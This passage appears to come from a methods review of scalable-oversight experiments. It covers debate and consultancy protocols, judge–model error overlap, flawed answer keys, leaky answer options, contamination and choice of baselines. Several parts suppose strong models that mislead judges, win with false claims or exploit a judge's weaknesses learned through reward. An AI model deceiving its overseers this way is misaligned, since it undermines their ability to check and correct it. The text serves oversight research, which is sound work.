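In all five pairs, including the two in which debate didn't help, the strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so the size of that advantage doesn't predict the results either. General ability does matter over a wide enough range. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that the overseer's performance in debate rose with its general ability. But a general rating is too coarse to predict how well one judge will do on one set of tasks.

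A short trial on the actual tasks is more informative. Elasky and colleagues recommend one before anyone spends much on debates. It could run as follows:

1. Collect a small set of the strong model's solutions and mark them with the answer key.
2. Let the judge label each solution right or wrong after seeing only the problem and the solution.
3. Let the critic label the same solutions. If the critic does no better than the judge, it has little to contribute.
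4. Run a few short debates and read the judge's reasoning, to see whether it tests the critic's claims or only repeats them.

The same trial works with human judges. A low score in step 2 also confirms that the judge needs help, which you can't learn from a leaderboard.

The choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of protocol does. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 66.1 on bare solutions and 83.3 after debates. When Elasky and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters, it scored 80.1 on bare solutions and 83.7 after debates, and debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

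### Mistakes that the judge and the strong model share

Two judges with equal scores can get different questions wrong. A judge who makes the same mistakes as the strong model is unlikely to notice them, so an experimenter should measure how much their mistakes overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency. Let *c*_obs be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the models' accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, this share should be about

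*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

*k* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Suppose a judge answers 140 of 200 yes/no questions correctly and the strong model answers 160 correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on about 112 questions and both wrong on about 12, so *c*_exp is 0.62. If they are actually both right on 131 questions and both wrong on 31, *c*_obs is 0.81 and *k* is 0.19 / 0.38 = 0.5. The judge then correctly answers only 9 of the 40 questions the strong model gets wrong, compared with about 28 if their mistakes were unrelated.

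On questions with more than two options, two models can both be wrong but choose different answers, and error consistency still counts this as agreement. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It uses the probability each model gives to each option and calculates how often the two would pick the same one. For *n* options, the agreement expected by chance is

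*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*n* − 1),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA then corrects for chance in the same way as *k*. It equals *k* when there are two options and each model simply names its answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others and found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). They also compared 130 models separately and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

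These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues did not study debate. They are still a reason to be careful when the judge and the strong model come from the same developer, as they did in every pair Elasky and colleagues used. A judge from another developer may share fewer mistakes with the strong model, but an experimenter should measure this. Both models' unaided answers to every question are enough to measure it.

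Adding judges doesn't correct mistakes that they all make. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of seven model judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges from 58.3% to 64.3% when they were a mixture of models with different personas, but didn't help when they were copies of one model.

### Small models supervising large ones

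In related experiments, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels from smaller ones, and the large models often did better than their supervisors (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). But these experiments differ from human supervision of a superhuman model in two ways that may make the results too optimistic.

The first difference is that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. If people train such a model on their own judgements, it may learn to reproduce them, including the mistakes. Today's large models have not been trained comparably to predict small models, and Burns and colleagues saw signs that larger models may even be worse at this.

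They also point out that large models' training text probably included many of the test tasks, at least indirectly. For example, online forums contain plenty of simple science questions. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have been written down by any person, and it may be harder to draw out.

Both differences affect experiments with judges too. A debater that could predict its human judge's mistakes would be harder to oversee than one that faces an unfamiliar small model. And a debater that explains a textbook question to a judge can draw on explanations people have already written for other people.

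Burns and colleagues began to address the problem of knowledge from training text. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer models that had learned from images without any labels. The newer models did considerably better than AlexNet. They also suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results are similar and so how much the differences matter in general.

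Goel and colleagues later repeated the training experiment with 12 pairs of small and large models on 15 language tasks. The large models improved most where their mistakes differed from those of the small models supervising them. They also learned to answer some questions that the small models got right but that a large model trained on the correct answers got wrong. The small models' supervision therefore added new knowledge as well as drawing out what the large models already had. But Goel and colleagues had first trained the small models on each task. On average, the small models started out 4.1 points more accurate than the large ones, an advantage that people supervising a superhuman model can't count on.

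The problem of prediction remains open. In the 2026 training runs on mathematics, the model had to learn its judge's weaknesses through reward, but a model trained on a lot of text about people may start with information about some human weaknesses.

### People and models judging the same debates

The most direct way to test whether a model can replace a human judge is to give both the same debates. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 121 claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued for and against each claim using reference sources. Of the 68 human judges, half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half held sceptical ones.

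After debates, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o, as a judge, was right 69.8% of the time, so the model looks like an excellent substitute in terms of average accuracy. However, its verdict matched the human one on only 67.9% of the debates. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 58%, so their error consistency is only about 0.24. Interpreting this figure also requires knowing how often two people agree with each other.

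Rahman and colleagues then gave the model judges personas that matched the participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about the pandemic. After debates, the personas didn't bring the models' verdicts closer to the participants' verdicts, but they raised the models' accuracy to between 77.3% and 78.5%. A persona that makes a model more accurate than the people it imitates probably doesn't reproduce whatever caused those people's mistakes.

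*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compares human raters with each other, but on a different task, rating debate speeches. Some models agreed with human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people did, and a good rating for a speech doesn't mean its conclusion is true.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the models without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and the other commercial models showed no significant change.

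Different starting points may explain part of this contrast. About half of the people began with a false general belief, because the experimenters had balanced the groups that way. Someone who chooses correctly between two answers 41.3% of the time could gain almost nine points by guessing at random, while a model that starts near 90% has little room to improve. After the debates, people were still less accurate than any of the commercial models. Gemma had plenty of room to improve, so its fall needs another explanation.

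The kind of judge can also change how large a method's advantage looks. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy by 10 points with human judges and by 22 points with a model judge, because the model did especially badly in consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found advantages of 10 points with people and 19 points with Qwen2.5-7B. In both cases, a team that used only the model judge would have reported about twice the human benefit. A practical compromise is to run the whole experiment with model judges and give a random sample of the same transcripts to people. The report should then give how often the model and human judges agree on individual questions.

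### Whether to train the judges first

Judges may do badly in debates only because they lack practice, and training them first would test this. For example, the gpt-oss judge that invented a special case for *n* = 0 might have done better after practice in tracing code. Training judges is also realistic, because a developer would presumably train its overseers.

Judges learn from being told whether their verdicts were right, but they may learn the subject itself, which narrows the knowledge gap that the experimenter set up, or the habits of one particular debater. Neither would help an overseer with a new kind of question whose answers nobody can check.

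Even a change to the judge's instructions can alter the measured gain from debate. Elasky and colleagues originally told their judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. When they removed these and similar instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's score rose from 69.2 to 77.4 in consultancy but hardly changed in debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The original instructions had led the judge to reject too many correct solutions, which made consultancy look worse than it was. The same change lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge began to return verdicts in the wrong format.

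An experimenter who trains judges should therefore use questions from a different subject and give the same amount of training for every protocol. Repeating the labelling trial afterwards will show how much of the gap remains. It also helps to have some untrained judges assess the same debates, and to include debaters new to the trained judges. If training helps only with familiar debaters, the judges have probably learned to recognise those debaters' habits.

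## Choosing questions whose answers are known

The gap between a judge and a strong model depends on the questions as well as on the models. An oversight experiment needs questions with a reliable answer key. The judge should often get them wrong when working alone, and the strong model should do better but still make mistakes. The table compares four imaginary sets of 100 yes/no questions.

| Judge alone | Strong model alone | What the experiment can show |
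|---|---|---|
| 95 right | 98 right | Very little. No method can add more than 5 correct verdicts. |
| 60 right | 98 right | Whether the judge listens. Copying the strong model scores 98, and there are only 2 wrong answers to catch. |
| 50 right | 52 right | Very little. The strong model has almost nothing to offer the judge. |
| 60 right | 80 right | Whether the judge checks. Copying scores 80, so a judge who scores 90 must have rejected some wrong answers. |

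*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment that came close to the third case. The researchers wanted pairs of programs, one right and one wrong, that human contractors would struggle to tell apart in 20 minutes without running the code. To get them, they had to use problems so hard that the model found a correct program only after many attempts. Model-written critiques then gave the contractors no significant help. The researchers suspect this was because the model had many attempts at each solution but only one at each critique. The result therefore provides little evidence about critiques of programs that the model can usually write.

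### What a wrong answer key does

Suppose the key is wrong on 10 of 200 yes/no questions, or 5%. A judge who gives the true answer every time scores only 95%, because each of those 10 correct verdicts counts as a mistake. If the errors in the key fall at random, a judge whose true accuracy is *a* will score

0.95*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*) = 0.05 + 0.9*a*.

A judge who is really right 80% of the time scores 77%, and one who is right 90% of the time scores 86%, so a 10-point advantage shrinks to 9 points.

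Errors in the answer key do much more damage if the experimenter selects questions that the strong model seems to get wrong. Suppose the key to 1,000 yes/no questions has 50 errors, and the strong model is truly right 90% of the time. The model disagrees with the key on 95 questions because the model is wrong, and on 45 because the key is wrong. Nearly a third of its 140 apparent mistakes are therefore correct answers. On those 45 questions, a protocol that persuades the judge to accept the correct answer will score lower than one that leaves the judge guessing.

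Something like this may have happened with the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of data sets for oversight experiments. The team chose 319 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, so that GPT-4 disagreed with the answer key on 80% of them. Two clinicians then answered each question, spending a median of 29 minutes on it. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the key's answer. The key or both clinicians may have been wrong, or British and American practice may differ, so the team left these questions out of its results. The team also used the Diamond subset of GPQA, which it had not selected for the model's mistakes. There, its experts' disagreements with the question writers led it to mark only 7 of 198 questions as unreliable.

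Very hard questions are also hard to write correctly. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. The reviewers accepted 668 questions as published, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The faults included wrong answers, ambiguous questions and missing conditions. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Some of this gain may come from the review process, which used models' answers as one source of evidence about which questions were faulty.

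For programming tasks, the answer key is usually a set of tests, which can accept a wrong program or reject a right one. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, and the transcripts revealed mismatches between the tests and the problem descriptions. The researchers used these findings to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

An easy way to find suspect answer keys is to look for questions where several models agree on a different answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every question where at most one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school statistics exam. But the models' shared answer can't simply replace the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks when at least half of the models chose the same answer against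 the key. An automatic check found that the key was wrong for 23.8% of the flagged questions and correct for 65.4%.

This method also misses questions where the models give the same wrong answer as the key. An experimenter who corrects only the flagged questions will tend to move the key towards the models' answers, so it is worth having experts check a random sample of the unflagged questions too.

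### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Many oversight experiments turn open questions into a choice between two answers, because this makes debates easy to set up and score. It can also make the judge's task much easier. Suppose the question is "What is the smallest prime factor of 1,007?" and the options are 19 and 23. The judge can divide by each and needs no help. Without the options, the judge would have to rule out every prime below 19 or trust that the strong model had done so.

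The options also determine which mistakes a model can make. A strong model might wrongly conclude that 1,007 is prime, but it can't give that answer when it has to choose between 19 and 23. The best answer may also be missing. A surgeon who reviewed the medical questions in another part of FindTheFlaws noted that in two of them, neither option was the best answer.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues measured how much multiple choice changes the task in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). They gave a small model difficult competition mathematics problems, once with answer options and once without. Agreement between its multiple-choice results and the correctness of its free answers was only 0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but its free answer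 was wrong.

They recommend letting the model answer freely and having a second model check whether the answer matches the key. Even a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 on the same scale. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 when it had the key and 0.72 when it judged the answers without it. Matching only works if the question is specific enough to have one correct answer, apart from differences in wording.

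An experimenter can also let the strong model write its own answer and ask the judge only whether it is right, as Elasky and colleagues did. The judge still chooses between two verdicts, but any mistake in the answer is the strong model's own.

### Checking whether the options give away the answer

Wrong answers written for an experiment often differ in style from right ones. For example, they may be vaguer or less carefully qualified. A judge who notices this can choose correctly without understanding the question.

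Chandak and colleagues tested whether the answer options contain clues to the right answer. They trained a small language model to pick it from the options alone, then tested the model on the options from questions left out of training.

| Question set | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, version 2 (two options) | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
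| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

Version 2 of TruthfulQA reduced the options to two because the right answer in the original was often recognisable as the odd one out, but other clues remained. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4-Turbo to MMLU, and the advantage over chance rose from 14 points on MMLU to 31 on MMLU-Pro. Better-written options can avoid the problem. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found no such clues in LEXam, a set of law exam questions, and attributed this to how its options are written.

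Clues in the options can distort an oversight experiment even if every protocol uses the same questions. If the judge gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right from the options alone, a score of 80 after a debate is a gain of 10 at most, although it looks like 30 compared with guessing. The check is simple:

1. Show the judge only the options, in random order, and ask for the right one.
2. Train a small model on the options from half of the questions and test it on the other half. Prompting alone can miss clues: the model that reached 41% on MMLU-Pro after training scored 23% without it.
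3. Where a model does well, ask it to guess the missing question.
4. Rewrite the wrong options if the model does well without being able to guess the question, and then repeat the check.

Step 3 comes from *BenchMarker* (2026), which gives the example of a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, which is less worrying because the model is then answering the intended question.

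Deleting every question that the judge answers correctly from the options alone is a poor remedy. A judge who guesses between two options will be right half the time, so this would throw away many good questions. The remaining set would also contain too many questions where the style of the options points to the wrong answer.

### Planted errors and natural ones

To test whether a judge can spot flawed solutions, an experimenter can plant errors in correct work or collect errors that models have made on their own. FindTheFlaws, a group of five data sets with solutions that experts have checked, contains both kinds. Most of the flawed solutions come with a description of what is wrong, so an experimenter can see whether a judge rejected a solution for the right reason.

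In a later version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested models released up to mid-2025 on two tasks. The models had to say whether a piece of reasoning was correct and describe any error. The table gives the best score any model reached on each task. An F1 score of 1 would mean every verdict was right.

| Data set | Where the flaws come from | Reliable samples | Best verdicts (F1) | Flaws correctly described |
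|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | GPT-4 altered experts' solutions, and the team reviewed the changes. | 190 of 190 | 0.87 | 87% |
| MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4 made the mistakes itself. | 222 of 319 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions, and experts revised most of them. | 382 of 396 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 put bugs into working programs and wrote arguments for and against each program. | 1,266 of 1,296 | 0.97 | 77% |
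| CELS (law, surgery and the invented language Lojban) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both answers, and experts marked each sentence. | 372 of 452 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 82% to 87% |

A correct verdict often came with a wrong explanation. The task was hardest when a flawed argument about a program reached the right conclusion. On these arguments, the best model described the flaw correctly 40% of the time and human experts 26%. In Python650, reviewers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion. An experiment that scores only verdicts would count all 323 as sound.

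McAleese and colleagues compared planted and natural errors in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and checked that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. The natural errors came from programs that earlier reviewers had rated poorly because of a clear fault.

The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. They also made reviewers' assessments more consistent, because every reviewer could see a description of the bug that a good critique should mention. But they were unlike the errors ChatGPT usually makes. McAleese and colleagues had trained a critic, CriticGPT, mostly on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. It did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more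 than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% on natural ones, perhaps partly because people find the planted bugs harder.

The natural errors in this experiment were also a biased sample, because a person had already noticed every one of them. An oversight method matters most for errors that people overlook. Both kinds of error may also differ from those of a model trying to deceive its judge, as Recchia and colleagues acknowledge about their own data. It is best to use both kinds and report the results separately.

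Planted errors need a check similar to the one for options. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models had difficulty, which suggests that the alterations left no obvious traces. Larger models did better, but their results are harder to interpret because a capable model may be finding the bug rather than detecting traces of the alteration.

### Questions that the models have seen before

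If a question and its answer were in a model's training data, the model may have memorized the answer. Suppose the judge has memorized 50 of 200 answers and gets 60% of the other questions right, for a score of 140, or 70%. If debate raises its accuracy on those other questions to 80%, its score rises to 170, or 85%. The measured gain is 15 points, although debate added 20 points on the questions whose answers the judge hadn't memorized.

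A strong model that remembers the answers makes few mistakes, and it may be able to defend an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Its behaviour on such questions is therefore a poor guide to what it would do on a new problem.

There is no certain way to detect this, but several simple tests help:

- Give the model the first half of a question and see whether it can continue word for word. If it can, it has almost certainly seen the question, but failing to do so proves little.
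- Change the details so that the answer changes. A model that only remembers that 1,007 is 19 × 53 won't be able to factor 1,073, which is 29 × 37.
- Compare accuracy on questions published before and after the model's training data ends. The two groups must be equally difficult.

Recchia and colleagues searched Google for their medical questions in May 2024 and kept only those whose answers did not appear on the first page of results. This makes it harder for a human judge to look up the answers, but a model could still have trained on MedQA itself, which had been public since 2021.

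### Question sets that still leave room

A question set is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores can hardly rise. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available sets for their 2026 experiments and found that most either were saturated or had unreliable answer keys. They chose CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2, the hardest sets they could find whose answers a program can check. Both sets may be easier for newer models.

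Elasky and colleagues also counted Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, among the few unsaturated sets. Such a list can go out of date within months, so an experimenter should first test the intended strong model on a sample of the questions. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam need extra care because its faulty questions can make a model seem to have more room to improve than it does.

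A question set on which the best models score near the maximum can still be used with an older strong model. Recchia and colleagues recommend tasks on which one model clearly beats the judge but falls short of the experts or the best model. In their tests, Python650 met this condition, as did the task of describing errors in the medical and Lojban data. The drawback of using an older model is that the results apply to models that developers may no longer use.

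An experimenter who wants to keep a current model as the strong model can select the questions it still gets wrong. Experts should recheck the answer key for each of these questions, because errors in the key will be concentrated among them. Another option is to ask for more than a verdict, such as a description of the flaw. On GPQA Diamond, the best model correctly described only 69% of the planted flaws, which left room to improve.

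Software can also generate new questions. For the Lojban questions, a program produced random sentences, a parser confirmed that they were grammatical, and scrambling their words gave the wrong options. No model can have seen these sentences. But one of the two expert reviewers argued that 18 of the 48 questions had no correct answer, because speakers disagree about some of the rules.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

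Developers mainly need oversight for questions without an answer key, such as whether a research plan is sound. The argument for applying experimental results to these questions is that the judge in an experiment doesn't see the key either. If a critic helps by pointing out a counterexample, the judge can test it whether or not a key exists. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate could break a vague judgement into smaller objections that a judge can check, such as that a research proposal relies on a hidden assumption about cause and effect, but their experiments did not test this.

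McAleese and colleagues have some evidence that critics trained on code are also useful for other tasks. They ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated as flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor read the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second reviewer gave answers rated as flawless a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

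However, the critic had selected the answers for review, and the contractors could read its arguments. Some contractors may have accepted a complaint because it sounded convincing. Without an answer key, we can't tell how many of the complaints were justified.

A more basic objection is that questions with reliable answer keys are unrepresentative. They have keys because someone found a way to settle them, such as a test or a proof, and a critic can often use the same evidence to convince a judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues accept that methods that do well in their experiments may do well only in fields where the truth is available.

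Recchia and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that a model may recognise the right answer from patterns it can't put into words. In their example, a model predicting the next word in a document may correctly rate one word as most likely but be able to argue more easily for another. A judge who rewards good arguments would then teach the model to choose the answer that is easier to defend. This may happen more often as questions get harder.

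Experimenters can look for early signs of these problems by running the same protocol on questions that become steadily harder to check. If the judge's accuracy falls, the judge may be making more random mistakes, or the strong models may be winning more often with false claims. The difference matters because random mistakes weaken the training signal, while a judge who reliably falls for false claims will teach a model to make them. Data sets with annotated flaws help experimenters tell the two causes apart by letting them check whether a critic's objection names a real error.

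## What a method is compared with

Suppose judges are right 72% of the time after reading debates. To tell whether this is a good result, we need to know how the same judges do on the same questions with a simpler procedure, called a baseline. Researchers use six main baselines, and beating each one supports a different claim.

| Baseline | How it works | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge answers without help. | The strong model's help improves the verdicts. |
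| Judge with full information | The judge also reads any text that the experimenter would otherwise hide. | The arguments help even a judge who has all the evidence. |
| Strong model alone | The strong model's own answer counts as the verdict. | The judge corrects more mistakes than it introduces. |
| Assigned consultancy | One model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. | The method separates right from wrong better than a single argument for a random side does. |
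| Open consultancy | One model argues for the answer it chose. | An opponent or critic improves on the way people ordinarily use a model. |
| Two separate consultants | Two models argue for different answers and never see each other's arguments. | The exchange between the models adds something to hearing both sides. |

### Baselines without any argument

A method should at least beat the judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues, who ran experiments on nine tasks in 2024, wrote that strong evidence for debate would be judges scoring significantly higher with debate than alone, and ideally as high as a judge who has read the hidden article. Their results, described earlier, fell short of both.

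The judge in the baseline should do the same task as the judge in the method. If a protocol asks the judge whether a proposed solution is right, the baseline judge should see that solution too. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested, solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself. But a judge who called every proposed solution correct would have been right about 62% of the time, because the strong model solved about that share of the puzzles. Elasky and colleagues therefore use the judge's score at solving puzzles itself only to measure how hard the task is. Their simplest baseline is the judge's verdict on a solution with no argument for or against it.

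An experimenter can also ask each judge for an answer before the debate and again afterwards, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* does. Every judge then has their own baseline, but the groups may start at different levels. The debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the consultancy group fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The changes differ by almost 19 points, but the final scores differ by about 9.

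The strong model alone is often the hardest baseline to beat. It also takes the least work to run, since the experimenter only has to ask the model for its answers and mark them.

### One judge with three different scores

Suppose every question in a set has two possible answers. A judge who reads an argument for only one answer accepts the argument 80% of the time if that answer is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong. When the strong model chooses which answer to argue for, it picks the right one 75% of the time.

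| Procedure | On 100 questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | The judge accepts 40 of the 50 right answers and rejects 20 of the 50 wrong ones. | 60% |
| Open consultancy | The judge accepts 60 of the 75 right answers and rejects 10 of the 25 wrong ones. | 70% |
| Always trusting the strong model | The strong model is right on 75 questions. | 75% |

Suppose debate brings this judge to 68%. That is 8 points above assigned consultancy, 2 below open consultancy and 7 below blind trust. A paper could truthfully report any one of these comparisons, but a reader who saw only that one would get the wrong impression.

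The example also shows that a judge can lower accuracy. In open consultancy, the judge rejects 10 wrong answers but also 15 right ones, so its verdicts are 5 points less accurate than the strong model's answers.

To see what moves each score, let *t* be the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, *f* the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and *p* the share of questions on which the strong model chooses correctly. Then

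assigned consultancy = ½ + (*t* − *f*) / 2,

open consultancy = *pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

The score for assigned consultancy depends only on the difference between *t* and *f*. This difference is closely related to the agent score difference, which measures how much more credit a judge gives for arguing the truth. The score for open consultancy also depends on how good the strong model is and how readily the judge accepts answers in general. A more suspicious judge might accept 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The difference is still 20 points, so assigned consultancy still scores 60%, but open consultancy drops to 50%.

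Open consultancy is therefore not always the tougher baseline, because an experimenter can weaken it by accident by telling the judge to be suspicious. The sceptical instructions that Elasky and colleagues first gave their judges probably weakened it for the Qwen3.5-35B judge.

The example uses the same 60% for wrong answers the experimenter assigned and wrong answers the model chose, an assumption that real data contradict. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse on the wrong answers the consultant had chosen, and they suspect this is because a strong model tends to go wrong on harder questions. If the judge in the example accepted 80% of the model's own wrong answers, open consultancy would score 65%.

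### The case for letting the model choose

Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy in 2024. He argued that it is usually a better way to get answers from a strong model than assigned consultancy, even if the model wants to mislead its judge. Researchers who test debate should therefore check that debate improves on open consultancy.

Roger's argument depends on how the developer trains the consultant. In assigned consultancy, the developer gives the model a random answer and rewards it for convincing the judge. In open consultancy, the model chooses both the answer and the argument, and the developer trains it to make the combination as convincing as possible. Suppose the best argument for the right answer convinces the judge more than the best argument for the wrong one. A model that argued for the wrong answer would get less reward, so training pushes it towards the right answer whatever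 its aims are. He would take the model's choice, not the judge's verdict, as the final answer.

Suppose, as in the example, that on every question the judge would accept the best case for the right answer 80% of the time and the best case for the wrong answer 60% of the time. Assigned consultancy would score 60%. With the same judge, a fully trained open consultant would choose the right answer 100% of the time, because that earns more reward.

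Figures like 80% and 60% are averages over many questions. For some questions, the wrong answer may be easier to defend, and the same training would then teach the model to choose it. If both arguments are equally convincing, an open consultant can mislead the judge just as easily as inform them, while assigned consultancy at least gives the right answer half the time. Roger responds that someone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of asking a model.

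The condition about training also affects how to read most published results. A model that has only been prompted to argue has not been trained on this judge's verdicts. If it chooses the right answer 75% of the time, that reflects its knowledge and earlier training, and is little evidence of whether training on those verdicts would keep it honest.

Roger expected open consultancy to beat debate in some situations, for example when the model can't predict what will convince the judge. Suppose the strength of each argument varies across questions with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0.1 for right answers and −0.1 for wrong ones. A judge who sees both arguments and picks the stronger is right about 56% of the time. In assigned consultancy, a judge who accepts any argument stronger than zero is right 54% of the time. But an open consultant who can't foresee the variation does best by choosing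 the right answer on every question. Roger said this model's assumptions were somewhat unrealistic. One is that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change the strength of either.

A free choice also lets a model work out the answer before committing to it. Suppose the question is "Is 1,007 prime?" A model assigned "yes" gains nothing by searching for factors, because finding 19 × 53 would only hurt its case. An open consultant can search first and then argue for the answer it reaches.

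### Whether an argument has a strength of its own

Akbir Khan, who had used assigned consultancy in his own debate experiments, objected that an argument has no fixed strength, because how convincing it is depends on the judge and the protocol. He could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who read either one alone might accept it. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two arguments and choose one. Roger's argument depends on the assumption that the truth is more convincing when a consultant argues for it alone, and Khan saw no reason to accept that assumption.

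We can't tell this from the 80% and 60% in the example, because they describe how the judge responds to single arguments. Suppose the judge read both arguments separately, accepted or rejected each, and tossed a coin whenever it accepted both or neither. The judge would score exactly 60%, the same as in assigned consultancy. To score higher in a debate, it would have to compare the arguments more closely than that.

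Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable models, because the interaction between arguments often matters. He thought experiments would have to show when this begins and on which tasks. Khan accepted open consultancy as the better baseline for AI control, which aims to limit the damage from models that may be scheming. The two disagree mainly about judges with a large gap in expertise.

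Another argument for assigned consultancy is that it is deliberately pessimistic. Kenton and colleagues describe the 50/50 assignment as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Such feedback would not train a model to prefer right answers. A baseline in which the model is right 75% of the time therefore benefits from honesty that the feedback did not produce.

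A related defence is that a judge can get a high score by trusting a model that is usually right, so overseers may respond by concentrating on the cases where they suspect a mistake. The proportion of wrong answers will be higher among those cases, which moves it back towards half.

A model that has learned that falsehoods are easier to defend might choose the wrong answer more than half the time, so 50/50 isn't the worst case. If it always chose the wrong answer, the judge in the example would score 40% in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues say that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Beating it shows that debate helps a judge more than a consultant with a randomly assigned side does, but doesn't show that a developer should replace ordinary feedback with debate.

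### What happened when models chose their side

Kenton and colleagues tested both open consultancy and open debate, in which one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. They reused existing transcripts, which already included a consultancy for each answer to every question. For open consultancy, they asked the strong model the question directly and kept the consultancy in which it had argued for that answer. For open debate, they marked the debater in each existing debate whose answer matched the model's.

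The judges therefore didn't know that anyone had chosen a side. Marking one debater also can't change the verdicts, so a judge's overall accuracy in open debate is essentially the same as in ordinary debate. The marking lets researchers separate the questions the strong model got right from those it got wrong.

The strong model chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges were very accurate when the model had chosen correctly and did badly when it had not. In open debate, they were somewhat less accurate when the model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

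On tasks where an article was hidden, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. The main reason is that the strong model is usually right, so an opponent usually argues against a correct answer. Suppose the model is right on 84 of 100 questions, and adding an opponent makes the judge 10 percentage points less accurate on those and 40 points more accurate on the other 16. The judge loses about 8 correct verdicts and gains about 6, so its overall accuracy falls even though it catches many more of the model's mistakes.

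Kenton and colleagues care most about whether the judge notices when the strong model is wrong, and open debate is clearly better on that measure. They suggest letting both debaters choose their answers freely, which would allow the debaters to agree. Elasky and colleagues later came close to this by letting the critic agree with the proposed solution.

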